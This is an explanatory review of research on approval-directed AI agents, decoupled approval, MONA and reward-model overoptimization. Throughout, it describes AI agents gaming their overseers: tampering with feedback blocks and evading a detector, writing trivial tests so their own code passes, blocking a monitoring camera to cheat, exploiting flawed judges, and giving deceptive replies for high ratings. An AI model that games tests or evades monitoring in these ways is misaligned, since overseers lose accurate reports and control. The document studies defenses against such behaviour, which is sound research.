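Suppose Arthur is writing a reply, and a deceptive one would get the highest predicted rating. A search through every possible reply would find it. An internally approval-directed Arthur would first choose what to think about. Hugh would approve of looking for accurate ways to answer the question, but not of looking for wording that would fool him, so Arthur would have no reason to search for the deceptive reply. If it came up by chance, Hugh would also have to approve of how Arthur chose among replies, and he might not approve of taking the one with the highest predicted rating without further checks.

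To predict whether Hugh would approve of a step, Arthur has to perform a calculation that has steps of its own. According to Christiano, this doesn't lead to an infinite regress because approval-direction stops at some low level. A program moves a number from one place in memory to another because that is the next instruction, without first predicting whether Hugh would approve. Above that level, the agent can follow simple rules that its designers or its training selected because they usually lead to approved behavior. Goal-directed agents also rely on instructions and rules that they don't evaluate each time.

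This answer shows that such an agent can run. Whether it avoids exploiting Hugh's mistakes depends on how the designers or the training process select those rules. *Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two standards for internal decisions. One selects each internal decision for its effect on V(a), Hugh's considered rating of the final action a. The other gives each internal decision i its own rating function, Vᵢ, which measures how good Hugh would consider that decision.

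The remedy requires the standard that uses Vᵢ, because training that selects internal decisions for their effect on V(a) rewards any line of thought that leads to an overrated action. Christiano prefers Vᵢ but notes that backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a neural network, can be seen as using simple rules to connect Vᵢ with V. If those rules are too crude, the system may in effect be using V(a). He did not think this would be a serious problem, but he was mainly answering the worry that an agent might reason with a flawed theory of rational choice. Hugh's rating of the final action would be a safeguard against that, but not against errors in the rating itself.

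Rating internal steps gives Hugh smaller things to judge, which should help because a small step is easier to understand and can't contain a whole plan to deceive him. But he can still misjudge a step, and there are many more steps to judge. Suppose a decision takes 1,000 steps, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of including an overrated option that ruins the result. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Some mistakes would be harmless and later steps could fix others, so the true risk could be much lower. Even so, Hugh would have to judge individual steps far more reliably than he judges final actions.

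Christiano points out that an agent built from approval-directed parts could make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considers this an advantage, because the agent as a whole could then be more capable than Hugh. But Hugh could no longer check the final action directly for mistakes, so his safety would depend on good steps adding up to a good decision. Christiano assumes that they do if Hugh is coherent, meaning that his judgments of the parts fit his judgment of the whole.

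The remedy could therefore reduce exploitation without starting a regress, but Christiano gives no proof that it would work in a capable agent. He thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether designers could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In 2014, he doubted that designers could produce an approval-directed agent by searching over whole agents and testing only their outward behavior, since they would have little control over what happened inside. He later became more optimistic about this.

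Christiano's recent view of the wider problem is more guarded. In *Paul Christiano*, an introduction to a November interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

### Separating the feedback from the action

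An agent that uses a fixed model of Hugh can't change its judge during use, but training the model, or training the agent on real feedback, still requires ratings collected in the real world. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues addressed the training stage with decoupled approval, a method for training neural networks based on part of Christiano's proposal.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action and then receives feedback on it. Suppose the agent can press a button that adds 100 points to every rating. It presses the button, receives a rating that includes the extra points, and becomes more likely to press the button again. Asking the person to rate every action before the agent takes it would prevent this, but the agent would have to wait for each rating.

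At each step, decoupled approval samples two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the query. Training uses the rating to change the probability of the query only. If the agent presses the button, the extra 100 points go to whatever action it asked about. Over many steps, these points do not favor any action.

The proof is short. Write π(k|s) for the probability that the agent chooses query k in situation s, δ(s, k) for the person's true approval of k, and c for the amount that the executed action adds to the rating. The average training update is proportional to

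E[(δ(s, k) + c)∇ log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k)∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k|s)].

Here E means an average, and ∇ log π(k|s) is the change in the network that would make k more likely. Because the agent draws the query and the executed action independently, the average of c times this change equals the product of their averages. The average change is zero because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the term containing c disappears, leaving the update the agent would have received without tampering. If the query is always the executed action, c depends on k and the term no longer disappears.

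Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw the blocks to change its apparent score. In the main task, the best strategy is to gather the small apples, then unlock a door and collect a large one.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
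|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning from rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

With Q-learning, a common family of training algorithms, most of the improvement came when the researchers replaced ordinary rewards with approval of one action at a time, before they added decoupling. The agent then stopped planning ways to reach the blocks, but it still moved them when it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling cut this opportunistic tampering by more than half. With policy gradients, another common family, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering.

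The researchers also tried training a network to detect tampering and penalizing the standard agent whenever the network detected it. The agent learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each one slightly, and tampered in 84% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't rely on detecting tampering, so the agent has no detector to evade.

The experiment did not test whether the method protects an overseer who misjudges actions. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and the theory also assumes that approval is accurate. If Hugh sincerely overrates an action, decoupled training will make that action more likely, just as ordinary approval training would.

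The proof also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. The false report breaks this assumption because it raises Hugh's rating of lying while lowering his rating of honesty. Uesato and colleagues call actions that increase their own ratings in this way "self-aggrandizing".

With decoupled feedback, the average ratings of the two reports follow the earlier equations, except that p is now how often the policy sends the false report. Training favors honesty when p is below 5/13 and lying when p is above it, whereas ordinary training would favor lying at any value of p. This fits the researchers' suggestion that their method may still help when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. Decoupled feedback also makes the person's job harder, because they have to rate actions the agent didn't take and imagine their results.

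### A learned stand-in and human pride

Christiano intended to build capable approval-directed agents through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which AI systems help a person make better judgments and developers train the next system on the results. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes rejects that plan because he doubts its algorithms would work well. But he argues that approval-direction might be worth keeping without IDA, and develops the two problems that Demski raised.

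A real person can't evaluate an AI's plans as it thinks. Byrnes estimates that one human considers several plans per second, or millions per year, while useful work by advanced AI might require billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in terms of the AI's own world model, which people may not be able to read. The AI therefore needs a learned stand-in for the person, and at some point the stand-in will differ from that person.

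The second problem is that even a perfect stand-in is limited to what the overseer understands. Suppose an AI is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that Byrnes made up. The overseer has no idea what it means, so accurately predicting the overseer's view doesn't help the AI decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. A later-approval agent could let the person judge the finished invention. Judging the plan in advance removes an incentive to manipulate people, but the person then has no finished invention to judge.

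One reader proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person can understand. The reader argued that an unfamiliar concept must have come from other concepts, which the AI might be able to explain, and that the simulated person could reject the plan if the explanation made no sense. Christiano had also hoped that AI assistants could help overseers understand what an AI knows, but he called it an open question whether they could explain enough. An AI rewarded for persuading the simulated person might also learn to give convincing but wrong explanations.

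Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that something like present approval can guide an intelligent mind. In his example, Alex admires an honest person called Hugh and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex badly wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking him. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh's disgust, and the plan becomes unattractive. Before acting, Alex judges the plan by what he imagines Hugh would think of it, rather than by how the real Hugh would probably react afterward.

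Byrnes attributes this feeling to a hypothesized innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when they think of themselves in ways that someone they admire would approve of. If he is right, this drive already discourages people from manipulating those whose approval they want. He acknowledges that the drive is only one influence on a decision and that Alex might still choose to deceive Hugh.

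The comparison between humans and AI may not hold. A reader of Byrnes's earlier essay *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* suggested that approval is hard to game in humans because the judge, whether internal or external, is as capable as the person producing the behavior. An AI might become much better at generating plans while its model of a person stayed the same.

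In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 follow-up, Byrnes considers the possibility that an AI's desires about consequences will eventually override its desires to act virtuously. He thinks an AI would need both kinds of desire. Human pride is therefore evidence that the mechanism can exist, but not that it would remain stable in a much more capable system.

A reader commenting on the March essay also objected that imagined approval has no corrective feedback. If Alex's idea of what Hugh values drifts away from what is actually good, nothing in the mechanism corrects it. The reader added that people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy seem to care mainly about the approval of real people. Byrnes replied that he was interested in what human brains can do, even if few people do it. Some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that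 nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it. This supports his claim that the motive exists, but doesn't explain how anyone would correct the drift. Byrnes said that his essay contained no plan for aligning AI.

Alex gains nothing by fooling the real Hugh because the imagined Hugh doesn't change in response, but for the same reason, the real Hugh can't correct Alex's picture of him. Designers could update an AI's model of a person with new ratings from that person, and decoupled approval could limit the AI's incentive to influence those ratings. The person would still have to recognize where the model was wrong.

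## Approval judged one step at a time

Designers can independently limit how hard an agent searches for a high score at each step and how many future steps count toward that score. An agent that looks only one step ahead can still compare a million possible replies and send the one with the highest rating, while an agent that plans fifty steps ahead may compare only a few plans.

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead the agent looks by training each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. It turns the idea behind approval-directed agents into a training procedure.

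The method targets multi-step exploits, in which two or more actions together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. For example, an agent might cover a camera so that it can cheat unseen later. In a single-step exploit, such as flattery, one bad action earns a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step exploits harder to catch, because early actions can undermine later evaluations or lead to situations no person has seen before.

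### What each method optimizes

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i, aᵢ for the action the agent takes there, and r for the reward. Training pushes the agent toward the action that maximizes one of these quantities:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sum runs to the end of the task. E is again an average, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards. It keeps the immediate reward, rᴵ, and adds the approval, rᴬ, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. As in Christiano's design, the agent can still carry out long plans because the overseer considers the future when judging each action.

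Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. This requires a causal chain from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. Every later situation and reward lies on such a chain in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas in MONA the chains end at the current step.

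A MONA agent therefore still has a reason to influence its current rating, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, but not to set up situations where high ratings will be easy to get later.

The theorem describes the incentives that training creates, but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. An agent might accidentally carry out the first half of an exploit because that action also looks good to the overseer, then find the second half one step away. It might also have picked up goals that its rewards don't describe, and pursue them over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental exploit much less dangerous than one that training searches for.

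### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In their main experiment with a language model, Farquhar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve short programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. A frozen copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

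The exploit is to write correct tests that are easy to pass. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The experiment gave the test rating a weight of 0.1. Ignoring small penalties, an ordinary agent would get a total reward of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for writing thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for writing trivial ones, so training favors trivial tests. MONA trains the first step on the weighted rating alone, which is 0.09 for both kinds of test.

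Both methods used the same ratings and rewards, and the researchers ran each one ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the setup heavily. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned whatever list it received, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

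The MONA agents earned a lower measured score than the ordinary agents, but their programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. A developer who saw only the measured score would have picked the worse agents. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried during training.

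In the other main test, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, so the agent should score only once. But if the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can put both boxes in the hole, and the extra point more than makes up for the extra moves.

The researchers based approval on how much reward a well-behaved agent could still collect from each new position. Blocking the camera delays the intended task, so it lowers this amount. Agents that looked only one step ahead did not learn this exploit, but agents that looked further ahead did.

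Adding random errors to the forecast made short-sighted agents less reliable at the task, but even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without using the exploit. In a grid where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they began to block it. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its exploits require, so they would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

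MONA might have worked only because its agents never tried the exploit. To check, the researchers started one set of runs with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained away this behavior in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA removes the incentive to block the camera, although the approval came from a calculation that had the intended behavior built in.

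### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's overseer has to base approval on a forecast of an action's results rather than on the results themselves. Suppose that in the programming task, the overseer instead rated each set of tests by having a frozen copy of the model write a program and counting how many tests the program passed. Trivial tests would get higher ratings because the frozen copy could pass them easily, so the agent would have a reason to write them even though its later reward no longer counted.

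In a third task, on loan applications, MONA prevented a two-step exploit that ordinary training had produced, but the exploit returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen model. Freezing the model stops the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still influence the frozen model's decisions. In terms of the theorem, computing approval from outcomes adds a causal path from the agent's action, through later events, to its present rating.

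Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Plans whose value the overseer can see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Exploits that the forecaster foresees but does not report |
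| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | Exploits that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most exploits, except those that need something the simulator lacks |
| The agent finishes the real task | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning allows |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to often be the right basis for approval, and they used it in their main experiments. Better forecasts, such as those from a prediction market, can be less safe. If traders spotted an exploit, they would correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it would score well.

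### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits because it doesn't limit the search within a step. In the running example, a MONA agent would still pick the deceptive reply because the reply is a single action. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery, which earns its high rating immediately.

The programming task also had an exploit of this kind. In *MONA*, a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty for long programs kept this from being the best strategy.

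Whether an exploit fits in one step depends partly on where designers draw the boundaries between steps. If the agent wrote the tests and the program together and received one combined score, writing the trivial tests would be a single-step exploit, and MONA would not remove the incentive to do it. The researchers advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. They acknowledge that this could be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

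They argue that single-step exploits are still preferable, because a single action is easier to judge, can do less damage and is more likely to be useless than dangerous. The exploits that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found in longer training fit this description (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). They trained one language model as a counselor and another as a story writer, rewarding each response with a learned model of human preferences. Training lasted 200 steps, with 512 responses per step.

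The preference models' scores kept rising, while quality on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. The counselor's benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the writer's from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The harm comes from the repetition, as it did with the human simulator that kept answering "I'm fine".

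Baldo and colleagues then retrained the counselor's preference model with about 15,000 new comparisons that favored replies without the patterns they had found. A counselor trained with the new model also improved and then got worse, mostly through different exploits. They had more success when another language model inspected replies during training and wrote penalties for suspicious patterns. With these penalties, the counselor finished at 3.80 and the writer at 60.5. This method works only for exploits that the inspecting model can detect.

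### Better than imitation, with a limit on surprise

An agent that looks only one step ahead can outperform the person who supplies the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues consider the case where approval equals the reward a person would go on to collect, on average, if they took over after the agent's action. They prove that an agent that perfectly maximizes MONA's objective then has an expected total reward at least as high as the person's, from any situation.

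For example, suppose a person does two tasks in a row, each worth 1 point, and gets each one right 70% of the time. A perfect imitator earns 1.4 points on average. When a MONA agent does the first task, the approval for each action includes the 0.7 points the person would average by taking over for the second. The right action scores 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, and a mistake scores 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. The agent chooses the right action, does the same in the second task, and earns 2 points. It avoids the person's lapses at every step, even though its approval is calculated as if the person will take over.

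The proof concerns the reward that the designers measure, and it assumes accurate forecasts. If the overseer overrates a harmful action, the agent can earn more measured reward than the person and still do worse in reality.

A reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer, if it was also an AI, could choose the actions itself. One of the researchers replied that true performance in the language-model experiments rose above its starting level, so training had added something the original model lacked. This comparison is weaker in the programming task because the researchers told the agent, but not the model rating its tests, to perform badly.

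Like Christiano's design, MONA discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer asked to rate the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it.

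Go has an exact definition of winning, so a strange move that leads to victory is good. In a task with an imperfect reward, a strange plan with a high score might be a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up some discoveries to avoid the exploits. In 2025, the researchers didn't think this was worthwhile for the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose exploits people can't reliably detect.

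They also had little evidence from realistic tasks. In the discussion of the blog post, they said they had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but had found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step training of language models working. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

### Replacing exact approval with a learned model

The camera experiment used approval that the researchers could calculate exactly. A real system would need a learned approval model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test such a model in the same grid.

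Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath then replaced the exact approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers trained on sampled actions. One predicted the probability of intended behavior, and the other predicted the probability of the exploit.

| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
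| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval model | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval model seems as safe as the exact one, but the agent usually failed to do anything useful, and Heath points out that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". The exploit is harder than the intended task, since the agent has to block the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. An agent that completes the intended task only 11.9% of the time would rarely complete the exploit, even if its training rewarded it.

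The failure was probably due mainly to too little training. The best run with a learned model lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Optimization finds a judge's errors gradually, so a run this short gives almost no evidence of what the agent would do under strong optimization. Heath notes that longer training might bring back either the intended behavior or the exploit. The classifiers may also have been too crude to teach the agent anything, and most settings had only one run.

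The setup also gave the overseer an advantage, since one of the classifiers had learned specifically to recognize the exploit. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work even when nobody can recognize the exploit.

Stronger optimization has defeated other learned judges that examine reasoning step by step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on difficult competition mathematics, using two such judges in separate runs. Under one judge, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%. When the researchers reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in score disappeared, which indicates that much of the gain had come from style.

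The other judge looked for mistakes and scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model had earned a perfect score without solving any of the problems. Its whole answer was one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and that sentence contained no mistakes.

These experiments did not use MONA, because each solution received a single reward that trained all its steps together. The problems were also so hard for a small model that its accuracy could not have risen much. But the judges gave high scores to worthless work, and a one-step horizon would not have corrected those scores. To find out whether learned approval is safe, researchers would need to train agents long enough to master the intended task, then check whether they still avoided tampering with the camera.

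## How exploitation grows with optimization strength

Designers can limit optimization even when they can't correct the judge. How much this protects depends on how true value changes as the system moves away from ordinary behavior.

### Measuring the distance from ordinary behavior

The usual measure of that distance is KL divergence. Write π₀(x) for the base probability of action x, and π(x) for its probability after optimization. The divergence is

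D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all actions. The logarithm measures how many times likelier an action has become, and the formula averages these logarithms over the actions that the optimized system takes. If every action it takes is ten times likelier than before, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

In the running example, making the deceptive reply certain takes a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, but a system can do damage with much less. A system that gives the deceptive reply 5% of the time and otherwise keeps the person's habits has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, yet its average true value falls from 4.3 to −0.8. A small divergence limits how often a system can take a rare action, but not how much harm the action does each time.

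### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Developers often train language models to earn a high score while paying a price for divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze this objective:

E[s(x)] − β D(π‖π₀).

Here E is again an average, s(x) is the score, and β is the price in points per nat. The policy that maximizes the objective is

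π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula as s(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z and substitute this into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(s(x)/β) as the evidence. The penalty preserves some of the model's original variety. Without it, the best policy would always produce the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores were perfect. But in the formula, each point of score counts as equally strong evidence, however unreliable the approval model is for that action.

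Applied to the running example, the formula gives these results:

| Price β | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of deceptive reply | Modeled approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.1% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.1% | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 5.4% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.21 | 35% | 8.7 | −30 |
| 0 (maximization) | 6.91 | 100% | 10 | −100 |

Mild optimization mostly replaces careless replies with excellent ones, because excellent replies are 99 times as common as deceptive ones in the base distribution. But deceptive replies score two points higher than excellent ones, so the formula multiplies their odds relative to excellent replies by exp(2/β), which is 2.7 when β is 2 and 55 when β is 0.5. As β decreases, true value peaks at about 4.9 near β = 2.5 and then collapses. Modeled approval rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that score would miss the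 collapse.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n needs no further training. The system draws n replies from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. In the running example, it gives the deceptive reply whenever at least one of the n draws is deceptive, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Chance of deceptive reply | Modeled approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
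| 1 | 0.1% | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.2 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.3 | −60 |

Ten is the best number of draws. With ten, the system finds an excellent reply about 64% of the time and rarely draws a deceptive one.

A short calculation gives the KL divergence. Rank all replies by score, and let v be a reply's percentile, from 0 to 1. One random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lies below v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ, so its probability density is n vⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from a single draw is

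∫₀¹ n vⁿ⁻¹ ln(n vⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for ten draws and 3.6 for a hundred. The formula is exact when no two draws can tie, and is otherwise an upper bound. Ties are common in the running example because it has only four kinds of reply, so the true figures are 1.0 and 2.4 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter bounds for when individual replies have substantial probability.

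Best-of-n also can't make any reply more than n times as likely as before. Quantilizers, which sample from the better-scoring part of human behavior, have a similar cap. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference how far a reply outscores the others, whereas under a KL penalty this matters a great deal. In the running example, best-of-15 and a KL penalty with β = 1 both have a divergence of about 1.4 nats, but the true value is 5.8 for best-of-15 and 1.5 for the penalty. The penalty makes the deceptive reply 54 times as likely as before, while best-of-15 makes it at most 15 times as likely. The protection from a limit on KL divergence therefore depends on the optimization method.

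### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022, and later research builds on their curves. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimized a language model against them. "True reward" in this experiment therefore means the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, not a human rating.

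Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the change in true reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the learned judge. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

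Better judges allowed more optimization. Training judges on more data raised the true reward and reduced the damage from over-optimization, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between the judge's score and the true reward.

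Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalized model scored higher than the unpenalized one but got no more true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as a proxy for true reward. Discouraging long replies did not remove the decline. Developers can't avoid the problem just by dropping the reward model, because the language model still learns from a limited set of preferences.

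Tasks with checkable answers give more direct evidence. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 solutions. On a set of hard reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues reduced the decline without weakening the search. They trained another network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical solutions to school mathematics problems. Its errors are larger on unusual solutions, so they subtracted its error from each solution's score. With 512 solutions to choose from, accuracy was 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning problems. Choosing the most familiar solution and ignoring the reward model raised accuracy on the reasoning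 problems to 22.1%, which suggests that the reward model was lowering accuracy there. In the running example, subtracting the error would help only if the deceptive reply looked unusual, and a deceptive reply can be written in an ordinary style.

### How much optimization a judge can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true values of replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The judge learns from M comparisons, and each possible reply has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. A policy with KL divergence K can then improve average true value by at most

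σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

A standard inequality limits the improvement to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise roughly with the square root of the divergence at first.

M limits improvement because M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, and the system has no useful information about the rest. The best of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data.

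They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and learned judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, but it sets a limit only on improvement, not on harm. A normal distribution also gives almost no probability to a reply like the deceptive one, which is many standard deviations worse than the rest.

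### When the curve has another shape

True value doesn't always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four curves that true value can follow under best-of-n and similar methods. The shape depends on whether true value rises or falls with score among the lowest-scoring replies, and whether it rises or falls among the highest-scoring ones.

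| Among the lowest scores, true value | Among the highest scores, true value | As optimization increases, average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Keeps rising |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Rises, then falls |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Falls, then rises |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Keeps falling |

The curve can turn more than once even when true value is bounded, contrary to their theorem, which states that it turns at most once. Suppose the person in the running example also writes one superb reply in ten million, with a score of 11 and a true value of 9. As n grows, average true value rises until n = 10, falls almost to −100 by n = 10,000, and climbs back to about 9 by n = 100 million, so the curve has two turning points.

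The table is correct if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the original example. Even then, the peak can lie below n = 1, in which case a designer who starts with one draw sees only a decline.

Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the peak, which uses a sample of replies with both scores and true values to calculate how much optimization would have been best. They combine it with a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n replies at random but favors higher scores. In a test where the score was misleading only for the top 5% of replies, the softer method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

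The method can correct only for errors that appear in the sample. In the running example, a sample of 100 replies would usually contain no deceptive replies, so the calculated optimum would be as many draws as possible.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when a judge occasionally makes enormous errors. It treats each score as the sum of true value and error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. With a light tail, extreme values become rare much faster.

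Consider a policy that makes actions with scores above t more common, until they occur with probability 10/t. These actions add at least 10 points to the average score. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare they were:

| Threshold t | New frequency | Cost if the base chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | Cost if the base chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 nats | 0.15 nats |
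| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 nats | 0.002 nats |

With the light tail, gaining the 10 points always takes about 10 nats of KL divergence. With the heavy tail, the required KL divergence falls toward zero as the policy uses rarer and more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence at the same time. If the extreme scores come from errors, these policies can have no more true value than the base distribution.

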